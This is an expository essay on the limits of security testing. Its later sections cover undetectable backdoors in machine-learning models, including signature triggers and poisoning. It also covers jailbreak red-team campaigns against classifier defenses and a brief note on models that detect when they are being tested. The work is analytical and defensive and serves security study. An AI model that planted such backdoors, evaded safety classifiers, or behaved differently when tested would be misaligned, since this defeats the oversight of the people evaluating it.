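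These properties can also break when programmers turn a design into a program. In McCullough's example, a system with nothing to cancel may either report that or stay silent. If a programmer makes the system always report, a public user can infer from silence that an unanswered secret message exists. The design permits everything this program does, but the program leaks because it never stays silent when there is nothing to cancel.

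Feedback is hard to avoid in practice. Networked programs constantly respond to one another, and an AI agent is also in a feedback loop when it uses a tool's output to decide what to ask the tool next. *Multilevel Security* adds that components may follow different policies or have conflicting requirements.

Computers that each follow a security rule can defeat its purpose when connected. The US Defense Department graded secure computers and limited the range of classifications each grade could handle. A B3 computer could generally hold Unclassified to Secret data, or Confidential to Top Secret data, but never the full range from Unclassified to Top Secret. If two B3 computers, one with each permitted range, were connected at the Secret level, they formed a system that handled data from Unclassified to Top Secret, which the rule was meant to prevent.

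*The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* (Tinto, 1992), written for the US National Computer Security Center, recommends that designers start with the security policy for the whole system, give each part its share of it, check each part against that share, and then confirm that the parts together enforce the policy. Tinto thought it was backwards to connect products first and then ask what policy they enforce, and compared this to doing the same with a VCR, a carburetor and a toaster. Starting with the policy is sound advice for someone designing from scratch, but Tinto noted that the people responsible for a system often had to build it from products they already owned, whose makers had never seen the policy.

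Finding the best secure way to connect existing systems can be very hard. In *The Complexity and Composability of Secure Interoperation*, Gong and Qian showed that most versions of this problem are NP-complete, even with very simple access rules, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. They also found that connecting systems securely in small groups, and then joining the groups, reduces the work.

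### Do flaws grow faster than size?

Ferguson and Schneier supported their claim that flaws grow faster than size with the counting argument, not with data, so it still needs to be tested by measurement. A weaker claim, that complex protocols have more places to go wrong, is easy to accept. The security researcher Steven Bellovin made this point on a cryptography mailing list, while noting that people can implement simple protocols badly too.

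*Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures* (Nagappan, Ball and Zeller, 2006) studied ordinary defects, not security flaws, that appeared after release in five Microsoft systems. Components with more complex code were more likely to fail, but no single set of complexity measures was the best predictor in all five.

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011) studied vulnerabilities in Firefox and the Linux kernel using 28 measures of how complex each file was, how often it had changed and who had worked on it. In both projects, 24 of these measures differed between vulnerable files and the rest. A model that combined the measures identified more than 80% of the known vulnerable files. An inspector using the model would have had to read at least 71% fewer files than one choosing files at random, but only about 28% fewer lines.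 The files it identified were evidently long, so its predictions partly reflected the fact that more code contains more flaws.

A file's security may depend on how many people have worked on it as well as on what it contains. Meneely and Williams (2008), in *Evaluating a Suite of Developer Activity Metrics as Measures of Security Vulnerabilities*, found that files in the Linux kernel were more likely to be vulnerable if several otherwise separate groups of developers had worked on them. This fits the OpenBSD case, where code was safe only as long as other code behaved as its author had assumed. But busy files may also attract more people who look for flaws.

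These studies support a link between complexity and flaws, but they compare files within a system. Testing whether flaws multiply as a whole system grows would require comparing systems of different sizes, and those comparisons are hard to interpret. Firefox and OpenBSD differ greatly in flaws relative to their size, which suggests that the kind of program and its developers' habits can matter far more than its length. Counting flaws by file also captures interactions poorly. Such a count would assign OpenBSD's TCP flaw to whichever file received the three-line repair, although the flaw lay in how several pieces of code fitted together.

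In the early 2000s, Richard Kuhn and his colleagues at NIST studied reports of failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database to find out how many conditions must coincide before a program fails. Most failures needed only one or two parameters to have particular values, and none needed more than six.

If that holds generally, testers don't have to try every configuration. They can choose a small set in which every combination of a few settings appears somewhere. For example, 30 on-off options form 435 pairs, and eight configurations can test every combination of settings for all of them. One configuration has every option off. Each option is on in four of the other seven, and no two options are on in exactly the same four, which is possible because there are 35 ways to choose four out of seven. Any two options are then both off in the first configuration, both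 on in at least one of the others, and each on without the other somewhere. The work of reviewing the pairs shrinks much less, because a person still has to think about what each pair might do.

The NIST results don't cover deliberate attacks well because they describe failures that people ran into during development or use. Such failures are mostly simple, since complicated combinations of conditions rarely occur by accident. A fault that requires 20 on-off settings to line up would appear in about one in a million random configurations, so it would hardly ever be reported, but an attacker who controlled the settings could still exploit it.

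The method also depends on testers choosing the right values for each parameter. The FFmpeg flaw requires an unusual value for only one parameter, the slice count, but that value must be extreme. In OpenBSD, a tester might have tried every combination of small and large starting points and still missed the narrow band about halfway around the circle.

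## Are there security flaws that no test can reveal?

A tester could have exposed OpenBSD's TCP flaw with a single packet, if it had happened to be the right one. Some other flaws show up only when a tester compares several runs of a system. A few others don't show up in any test that could finish in a reasonable time.

### When one run is enough

In 1977 Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of acceptable runs. A program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

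A property $P$ is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair the damage. If $\sigma$ is a run and $\sigma_i$ its first $i$ states, then

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \beta : \; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where $\beta$ is any way the run might continue. "Nobody opens a file without permission" is a safety property. A tester who sees one unauthorized opening can stop there, because nothing that happens later will make the run acceptable.

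"Every request eventually gets an answer" is a liveness property. A tester who has waited an hour can't conclude that the system has violated it, because the answer might still come. Engineers usually avoid this problem by setting a deadline. "Every request gets an answer within ten seconds" is a safety property, which a tester can refute by timing the responses.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every rule about individual runs combines a safety property and a liveness property. If all security requirements were such rules, any breach of a requirement's safety part would show up in one finite run.

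### Secrets take two runs

Whether a system keeps a secret depends on how its runs compare with one another, not on any run by itself. Suppose a lock checks an entered code against a four-digit PIN one digit at a time from the left, taking a millisecond per digit and refusing at the first wrong one. If somebody types 7000, the lock refuses after one millisecond when the PIN is 4305, but after two when the PIN is 7305, because the first digit matches.

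Both refusals are correct, but the difference in how long they take reveals whether the first digit is 7. An attacker can type 0000, 1000, 2000 and so on, see which guess takes longest to refuse, and then do the same for the next digit. This takes at most 40 guesses, while trying every PIN could take 10,000.

No rule applied to one run at a time can forbid this leak. The rule has to allow refusals after one millisecond, because a lock that refuses every wrong guess after one millisecond keeps its secret. It has to allow refusals after two milliseconds for the same reason. It therefore allows every run in the example, even though the lock in the example leaks its secret.

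Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave a name to requirements of this type. An ordinary property specifies which runs are acceptable, while a hyperproperty specifies which sets of runs are acceptable. If $T$ is the set of all runs in which somebody types a wrong PIN, the lock should satisfy

$$\forall t, t' \in T: \quad \text{guess}(t) = \text{guess}(t') \;\Rightarrow\; \text{time}(t) = \text{time}(t')$$

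The formula leaves out correct guesses because the lock has to treat them differently. Even a perfect lock reveals a little about the PIN, since each refusal rules out one possibility.

Every policy Clarkson and Schneider examined about what outsiders may learn was a hyperproperty that no rule about single runs could express. But a tester can catch the lock's leak by typing the same wrong guess into two locks with different PINs and timing both. Clarkson and Schneider proved that this method works whenever some fixed number of runs is always enough to show a breach. A tester can run that many copies of the system side by side and treat them as one larger system, and the requirement is then an ordinary safety property of the larger system.

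Testing the lock this way takes more work than ordinary testing because the tester has to vary the secret as well as the input. The tester also has to measure what the attacker will measure, because a tester who compares only the lock's answers will see two refusals and pass the lock.

Sometimes comparing two runs isn't enough to reveal a flaw. Suppose a company splits a master key into five shares, all of which are needed to rebuild it, and a server reveals one share each time it restarts. Four runs can't expose the key, so a tester sees the breach only by combining five runs that each revealed a different share.

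For other requirements, no finite number of runs can prove a breach. McCullough's systems, which could answer "nothing to cancel" or stay silent, were meant to satisfy a requirement of this type. Roughly, anything a public user sees must also be possible with any other secret activity. Suppose a tester sees "nothing to cancel" in many runs without secret messages and never in runs with them. The tester still hasn't proved that the missing combination is impossible, because it might turn up in the next run. Clarkson and Schneider showed that finite testing is limited in the same way for a family of secrecy policies.

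This logical limit matters less in practice. If the report appears in half of a thousand runs without secret messages and in none of a thousand runs with them, the tester has overwhelming evidence of a leak. The requirement is also weak, because the combination only has to be possible. A system that produced it once in a million runs would meet the requirement and still leak.

Researchers have since developed better tools for requirements that span several runs. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys formal languages for stating these requirements and algorithms for checking designs against them or monitoring systems as they run.

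### A secure specification and a program that leaks

A program can meet its specification and still leak a secret that the specification seems to protect. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox, because refinement is their term for turning a specification into something more definite.

In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a specification allows a program to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit $h$, and doesn't say how to choose. Whatever $h$ is, the output could be 0 or 1, so the possible outputs reveal nothing about $h$. A program that always outputs $h$ produces only outputs the specification allows, but anyone who sees its output learns the secret.

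Making a specification more definite preserves any safety property it already satisfies, because this only removes possible runs. If none of the original runs was bad, none of the remaining ones is. But secrecy in this example depends on the removed runs. An output of 1 reveals nothing as long as the program might also have produced it when $h$ was 0. McCullough's design leaked for the same reason once a programmer made its reports automatic.

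Some computer scientists think the specification was never secure. *A probabilistic approach to information hiding* quotes Roscoe's remark that it would take a lot of sophistry to argue that a process is secure if it may behave as though it were insecure. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't help a tester who has only the specification to work from.

One way to avoid the paradox is to write the stricter kind of requirement used in the lock example, under which runs that start out looking the same to an outsider must go on looking the same. If a specification has no two runs that start out looking the same and later look different, removing some runs can't create such a pair. The other way is to restrict how programmers may refine a specification. Morgan, in *The Shadow Knows*, proposed rules under which a program may reveal no more than its specification does. They forbid replacing "choose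 $v$ from a set" with "set $v$ to the hidden value". Researchers still consider the problem difficult. Kammüller (2024), in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II*, applied a solution in a framework for modeling insiders and infrastructure.

### Random numbers that somebody can predict

"Choose a number at random" is an especially risky specification, because any output satisfies it. A tester could have caught Debian's faulty key generator by comparing keys from different runs, but a careful saboteur can build a generator that passes that test.

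NIST publishes a set of 15 statistical tests for random number generators. They typically take a million bits of output and look for patterns such as too many ones or long runs of the same bit. In the document describing the tests, Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) warn that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator as fit for a particular use, and that such tests can't replace trying to break the generator.

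Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, showed that these tests miss flaws in example generators from NIST's own document. One starts with 127 bits and sets each new bit to 0 if the previous bit equals the one 127 places back, and to 1 if not. Its output passes the tests, but anybody who has seen 127 bits in a row can calculate all the rest. In another generator, one byte in every 64 follows a cycle that repeats after 1,024 bytes, and the tests don't detect it. Saarinen also noted that the output of a standard cryptographic algorithm passes even if the algorithm has no secret seed and anybody can reproduce the output.

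Better tests would catch the weak generators. But cryptographers have a definition of generators that no feasible test can catch. Let $G$ be a program that stretches a short random seed $s$ into a long string, and let $u$ be a truly random string of the same length. $G$ is pseudorandom if, for every efficient test $D$,

$$\bigl|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\bigr|$$

is negligibly small. Whatever the test looks for, it finds it about as often in $G$'s output as in truly random strings. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe that there are, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

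Suppose a manufacturer builds a cryptographic pseudorandom generator into a device and keeps a copy of the seed. A tester without the seed can't tell the output from random bits, but the manufacturer can calculate every key the device will produce. Comparing devices doesn't help if each has its own seed. A tester with unlimited time could try every seed, but a 256-bit seed has about $10^{77}$ possible values.

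The problem would remain even if one-way functions didn't exist. The manufacturer could record a trillion bytes of genuine random noise, enough for about 31 billion 256-bit keys, keep a copy, and sell a device that plays back the recording. The output would pass every possible test because it really is random. The device is insecure because the manufacturer also knows the output, and no examination of the output can show that.

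A saboteur may not need to know the seed. *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators* (Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, 2016) studies generators whose designer chooses public settings with a secret trapdoor that makes later outputs predictable. It shows that building one is equivalent to building public-key encryption whose encrypted messages look random. For example, a generator could encrypt its internal state so that only the saboteur can decrypt it, then publish the result as its random-looking output. Dual EC, a generator that NIST had endorsed, had a backdoor of this type that let a saboteur recover its state from one output.

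These results show that examining a generator's output can't establish that the generator is good, but they don't show that any particular generator is bad. Evaluators can also review the design, check that the program produces the published outputs for known seeds, and examine the raw noise from a physical source before processing hides its flaws. Saarinen thought the statistical tests did more harm than good by creating false confidence, and wanted NIST to withdraw them. In 2022 NIST decided to revise them instead.

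Users may also be able to protect themselves without finding out whether a backdoor exists. In *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs*, Ball, Dodis and Goldin (2023) studied ways to process the output of several suspect generators so that any backdoors in them become useless.

### Backdoors in machine-learning models

Machine-learning models can also have backdoors that tests can't find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that decides whether to approve loans. The bank tests the model on past applications that the company hasn't seen, and it does well. But the company has built the model so that a small change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, gets the loan approved, and it charges applicants for making that change.

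One way to build such a backdoor is with a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company adds a signature check to the classifier. If the last digits of an application are a valid signature of the rest, the check overrides the normal decision. Otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as before. To find an application that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature.

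Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this method works on any classifier if one-way functions exist. An efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see the results can't distinguish the altered classifier from the original. Even someone with the code can't efficiently find an input on which the two differ. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the signature check is hidden, so a person reading the code might recognize it.

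They also proved a stronger result for a simpler type of model, whose backdoor stays hidden even from someone with a complete description of the model and its training data. The model is built with a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer. The first set of weights is random and never changes, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the results. The saboteur follows the method exactly, except that the "random" weights contain a hidden pattern. Adding a secret key to an input then flips the model's decision.

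Noticing this pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Some encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers depend on the same kind of problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version for networks with one hidden layer of a more common type, called ReLU. That version instead assumes that it is hard to find a small, tightly connected group of points hidden in a random graph.

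A bank could require a specific training method and data, and check that the company used both, but still get a backdoor if it let the company choose the random numbers. But anyone who sees an application before and after the change can find this backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other, a weakness the signature backdoor doesn't have.

Goldwasser and colleagues summarized their findings as showing that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. What they proved about testers who can inspect the model is narrower and covers two simple types of network. Training a large modern model changes all of its many layers, and their paper left open whether a backdoor hidden in the random starting weights could survive that process. The theorems show that clean test results can't rule out a backdoor if the model's supplier might have planted one,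 but they don't show that any particular model has one.

A buyer may still be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The 2022 paper suggests adding random noise around each input and averaging the model's decisions, so that small secret changes to the input have little effect. The buyer has to know roughly how small the changes are, because a saboteur who knows the amount of noise can make larger ones.

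Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed defenses that depend on knowing something about the correct answers, not about the model. A classic trick in computer science illustrates the idea. Suppose the correct answer $f$ is known to satisfy $f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r)$ for whole numbers that start again at zero after some limit. Instead of asking a suspect model $h$ about $x$, the user picks a random $r$ and calculates

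$$h(x + r) - h(r)$$

Each of the two questions is random on its own, so the saboteur can't steer either toward the backdoor. If the model is wrong on one input in a million, the result is wrong at most two times in a million, even if $x$ triggers the backdoor. The method needs no access to the model's weights, but few real tasks have answers with such a simple structure.

How the saboteur plants the backdoor also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can only supply mislabeled training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognize the secret trigger, then a defender with as many correctly labeled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the trigger too. But the result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part to obtain.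 It also doesn't apply to attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues imagined, and it doesn't cover every backdoor in a language model.

### Whether an access right can leak

No algorithm can answer questions like Saltzer and Schroeder's about O'Hara and file X for every system, even if the program that enforces the permissions has no bugs. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved this in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976).

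Their model is a table with a row for each user or running program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists rights, such as "read" or "own". A system has a fixed list of commands that check whether certain rights are present and then change the table. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it in a cell that didn't have it. A leak can be legitimate, so before asking whether a right can leak, the owner of a file removes from the table everyone trusted to pass that right on.

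Harrison and colleagues showed that such a table can imitate any computer program. Each user represents one cell of the program's memory, and the user's rights record what the cell contains. The commands carry out the program's steps, and a particular right appears only if the program finishes. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. An algorithm that decided whether any right could leak would also decide whether any program finishes, so it can't exist.

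Testing can still find any leak that exists, because every leak takes a finite number of commands. A tester who tries all sequences of one command, then all of two, and so on will eventually reach it. The theorem implies that no general method can calculate the length at which the tester may stop. If one could, trying every sequence up to that length would always show whether a leak exists, which the theorem rules out. A tester who has found nothing in any sequence of up to a million commands can't know, from the theory alone, whether a longer one would cause a leak.

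For a particular system, there may be a limit on the length. Harrison and colleagues proved one for systems in which each command makes only a single change to the table. If there are $g$ kinds of right, $s$ users and $o$ things to use, counting the users among the things, a system that can leak can get to the point of leaking in at most

$$g(s+1)(o+1) + 1$$

commands. With four rights, ten users and twenty things, that is 925. They also gave a fast way to get the answer without trying every sequence. But such systems are unrealistically simple, since even creating a file and recording its owner takes two changes.

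A real computer has limited memory, so in principle somebody could check every table it can hold. Harrison and colleagues showed that this is still very hard in general, even if the commands can't add users or files. It probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

They noted that their theorem doesn't show that any particular system leaks, or that it's impossible to prove that one doesn't. They compared it to a result about grammars. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether some sentence has two readings, but people can prove that the grammar of a particular programming language is unambiguous. They told researchers trying to verify operating systems not to be discouraged, but to look only at individual or restricted cases.

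In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more restricted system for which an algorithm can decide the question in time proportional to the system's size, according to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a computer security textbook. Designers can therefore choose rules simple enough for an algorithm to determine whether a right can leak. But this analysis covers only the rules, and an attacker can still get around them through a bug in the program that enforces them.

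## What does it show when skilled attackers fail to break a system?

Even when an algorithm has found no problem with the access rules, somebody still has to attack the program that enforces them. Beta testers rarely do this, so most insecure products would get through a month of beta testing without a security report, as a secure one would. If a capable red team fails to break the system in a month, that is better evidence of security, but how much better depends on who the attackers were, what they could see and how hard they tried.

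Schneier said in his June 1999 talk that he never tested a product purely from the outside, although clients regularly asked him to. Outsiders do find flaws that way, but they spend much of the client's money working out how the product is built, so he wanted the source code and design documents. He also warned that anyone can design a cipher that they cannot break themselves. Cryptographers had by then broken four of the 15 candidates for a new US encryption standard, one of them in the question session after its presentation, although the designers had presumably tried to break all four first.

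### A prize that nobody claims

Some companies used to offer a large prize to anyone who could break their product, then cite the unclaimed prize as proof that it was secure. In December 1998 Schneier gave three reasons not to believe them.

An unclaimed prize in a cipher-cracking contest is weak evidence of security, partly because the rules are usually unfair. Cryptanalysts normally assume that the attacker knows everything except the secret key, but many contests hid the algorithm and gave out only an encrypted file. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL offered a prize to the first person to decrypt such a file. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly and agreed that it was badly flawed, but nobody ever won the prize.

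Nobody controls the effort that goes into a prize contest. Ten people who each spend 100 hours on one may all try the same ideas, and they may not be competent. The pay is also poor. At $125 an hour, which Schneier called conservative for a competent cryptanalyst, a $10,000 prize pays for two weeks of work. He thought that was too little time even to dig through the code. The cryptanalyst also risks earning nothing if somebody else wins first.

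Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to steal a book from his house. If nobody did, the local burglars might not have heard of the offer, or one might have got in and decided to come back when there was something better to steal. eWeek's *Hacker Challenges Are an Extremely Poor Testing Technique* (2001) similarly argued that a skilled attacker who finds a software flaw may keep it for his own use. It still called such challenges a valuable supplement to a serious testing program, because outsiders bring fresh approaches.

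These objections apply to badly designed contests. Schneier approved, for example, of the challenges that the company RSA set for factoring large numbers, because researchers already wanted to solve that problem and everybody knew exactly what it was. His own firm offered $10,000 for the best criticism of its cipher Twofish, without specifying what counted as a break. We learn more from an unclaimed prize if the organizers publish the design, pay enough to attract experts, and know who tried and for how long.

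### Insecurity can be observed, security cannot

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argued that even a perfect contest could not show that a system is secure, because security is partly a claim about the future, and an attack may still come. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but that does not refute the claim that the password is insecure.

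He was most interested in the consequences for security advice. Suppose an expert says that every secure system must have some measure $X$. A critic could refute this only by producing a secure system without $X$, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. No evidence can therefore refute the claim that $X$ is necessary, although a single successful attack on a system with $X$ refutes the claim that $X$ is sufficient. As a result, experts can add measures to the list of recommendations after new attacks, but no observation can justify removing one.

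People who treat every sufficient security measure as necessary can end up asking for more than anyone can do. Herley's example is the advice to use a different password for every account. For 100 accounts with reasonably strong random passwords, that means remembering about 4,525 random bits, which he compared to memorizing the first 1,362 digits of $\pi$.

Comparing people who follow security advice with people who don't may not show whether the advice helps. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience unless a ship sinks. Herley proposes stating the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference, so that seeing no difference under those conditions counts against the measure. A red team can create those conditions, for instance by attacking a system with its main defense switched off to see whether the backup works.

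A red team's employer can make a claim that evidence could refute, such as "these five people, with the source code, will not get in within 40 hours". That claim covers only those attackers and that time limit, so any conclusion about other attackers requires generalizing, as in any other science. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts this and suggests that security claims should develop the way the philosopher Karl Popper thought scientific theories do, with each counterexample forcing a better claim. On this view, a claim that has survived serious attempts to refute it deserves more trust than one that nobody has attacked.

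### How far a clean result should move an opinion

Kaur worked out how much more trust, for tests that send an AI model a fixed set of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. The method compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model gives a harmful answer to a fraction $p$ of such requests. Under the other, it is safer and does so at half that rate, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. If all $n$ answers are harmless, the likelihood ratio is

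$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

$\Lambda$ is the probability of a clean result from the riskier model divided by the probability of one from the safer model. Multiplying the prior odds that the tested model is the riskier one by $\Lambda$ gives the updated odds. If $\Lambda$ is near 1, a clean result barely changes the odds.

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, someone who began with even odds that its rate of harmful answers was 1% or 0.5% should now give the 1% rate a probability of about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the probability of the higher one falls only from 50% to about 44%. Even a model that never answers harmfully is only 1.7 times as likely to produce a clean result as one with a 0.1% rate.

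| Harm rate of the riskier model | How strongly 520 clean answers favor the safer model | Clean answers needed to favor it tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 to 1 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 to 1 | 460,514 |

The rarer a harm is, the less evidence a tester gains from not finding it. Kaur supposes that a tester can run at most 100,000 independent prompts. If the rate in question is below about 1.4 in 100,000, getting no harmful answers to any of them shifts the odds by less than a factor of two. Lowering this threshold tenfold takes ten times as many prompts. Stricter scoring can help more, because counting borderline answers as harmful raises the rate, so the same number of prompts provides more evidence about it.

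These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but test designers often write many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variations and a model's answers to them are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 150 independent ones.

Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who call them worthless. On 520 prompts, a model with a 1% harm rate would produce about five harmful answers on average, and a safer model with about half that rate would produce two or three. Seeing only one harmful answer therefore favors the safer model, and a clean result is even stronger evidence for it. But this concerns how often a model fails. Kaur agrees that a reproducible harmful answer shows that the model can produce it, a possibility that no clean result can rule out.

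### Would the same testers have broken a weaker system?

When attackers adapt as they go, their prompts aren't independent, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts by an expert. A second trial needs another person who starts afresh.

Suppose a campaign breaks an unsafe system with probability $q_1$ and an acceptably safe one with probability $q_0$. A failed campaign then favors the safe system by a factor of

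$$\frac{1-q_0}{1-q_1}$$

If a campaign by skilled attackers breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, its failure multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. A tester using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless answers to get equally strong evidence, at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the same campaign also breaks 85% of safe systems, its failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5, because the attackers break nearly everything and fail mostly by chance.

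The formula also shows why a failed cracking contest can be weak evidence of security. If amateurs would break 1% of unsafe systems and no safe ones, their failure multiplies the odds that the system is safe by only 1.01. In both bad cases, the testers' chance of success hardly depends on whether the system is safe.

Testers can estimate $q_1$ by attacking a reference system that its owners know to be unsafe. Kaur writes that AI laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their testers break them. The other probability is harder to estimate because it requires a system already known to be acceptably safe. The method also assumes that the real target behaves as the reference did, which may be false of a model that can detect when it is being tested.

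### Two tests of one defense

Anthropic tested a defense against jailbreaks first in private and then in public, with different outcomes. The defense consists of classifiers, separate AI models that read what goes into and comes out of the main model and block dangerous material. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the private test, which lasted two months. Anthropic invited 405 people, and about 183 took an active part. They were asked to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on all ten.

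Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The testers submitted 113 reports, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. No report answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the graders required the same detail as an unprotected model's answers, no report answered more than five questions.

The program avoided several faults of the old contests, because Sharma and colleagues described the defense to the testers, paid them for partial success and estimated the hours they worked. But the tested version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The testers also earned their money once they had half the detail, and might have gone further for a larger reward.

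One report at first looked like a completely successful attack, but a mistake in the software around the classifiers had let testers receive a short stretch of text after a classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the claim is about the classifiers, but an attacker would not have cared which part had failed.

The second test was open to the public for a week in February 2025 and used eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's own account of both tests, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

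The two outcomes are compatible with a defense of the same strength, and the first test's clean result could easily have been luck. If testers find a universal jailbreak once in 3,700 hours on average, 4,720 hours of testing will produce none about 28% of the time, or 42% at the low end of the estimated effort.

The tests also measured different things. In the public test, an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, while private testers could usually resubmit only once after feedback. Anthropic argued that the instant grading made the public test easier than a real attack, since a criminal could check an answer only by trying it out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in real use it could have updated them. But a real attacker may have more than a week.

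*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found invalid comparisons throughout the research on jailbreaks. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that worked, and conclude that the model with the lower rate is safer. The comparison makes sense only if both rates estimate the same quantity, with the same kind of attacker, the same goals and the same definition of success. Otherwise it is like comparing three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on another.

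How a study defines success can greatly change the rate it reports. Some studies give each attack one try, while others give it many and count the best result. An attack that works 1% of the time per try will succeed at least once in 100 tries about 63% of the time, so the same attack on the same model could be reported as either number. Human or automated judges add further error when they score the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that even a precise definition can be useless. For example, one could define a harmful answer as any answer containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly.

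### Four versions and a few flaws

Anthropic later improved the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions and ranked them by how many high-risk flaws the testers found per thousand attempts. A high-risk flaw was an attack that got usable answers to more than five of eight questions. Testers found 13 flaws in 695,000 attempts on the oldest version and one flaw in 198,000 attempts, or about 1,736 hours, on the newest. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the newest version.

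Testers found only one flaw in 198,000 attempts against the newest version, a rate almost three quarters lower than the oldest version's. At the oldest version's rate, they would have expected 3.7 flaws, and would have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The version just before the newest had five flaws in 569,000 attempts, and at that rate the chance of finding one or none would be close to 50%. Both calculations treat attempts as independent, which overstates the evidence. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments between versions, and the classifiers were guarding different models. The newest version refuses only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and may well be the strongest, but the counts alone don't establish that it is stronger than its predecessor.

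A system that one group of attackers fails to break can still be broken by another. Paid testers made those 569,000 attempts on the earlier version without finding a jailbreak that answered all eight questions. According to a footnote in their paper, experts outside the program then found universal jailbreaks for it, using substantial effort and automated tools.

### What it costs to break in

If testers eventually break every system they try, their success doesn't distinguish strong systems from weak ones, but they can still compare how long each system takes to break. *Conference Report*, an account of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, describes an experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in which students tried to break into a system. The times between break-ins followed an exponential distribution with an average of four hours. Under that distribution, a system that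 has gone a day without a break-in is no more likely to survive the next hour than one that attackers have just started on.

In the early 2000s, Stuart Schechter proposed a way to estimate what it costs to find a flaw in a product. The company publicly offers to buy any new flaw and raises the price until somebody sells. That price roughly indicates the cost of finding a flaw, and an unclaimed offer suggests that the cost is higher than the offer. This holds only if capable people know of the offer, trust the company to pay and can't get more elsewhere, so Schneier's doubts about prizes apply here too.

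The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long for one model as for another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reported that the time had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That is real progress, which a simple verdict of "broken" would have hidden, but several hours of expert work was still enough to find a jailbreak.

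FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures how much money it takes to jailbreak a model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that in July the group ran 1,500 attacks, all built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,200.

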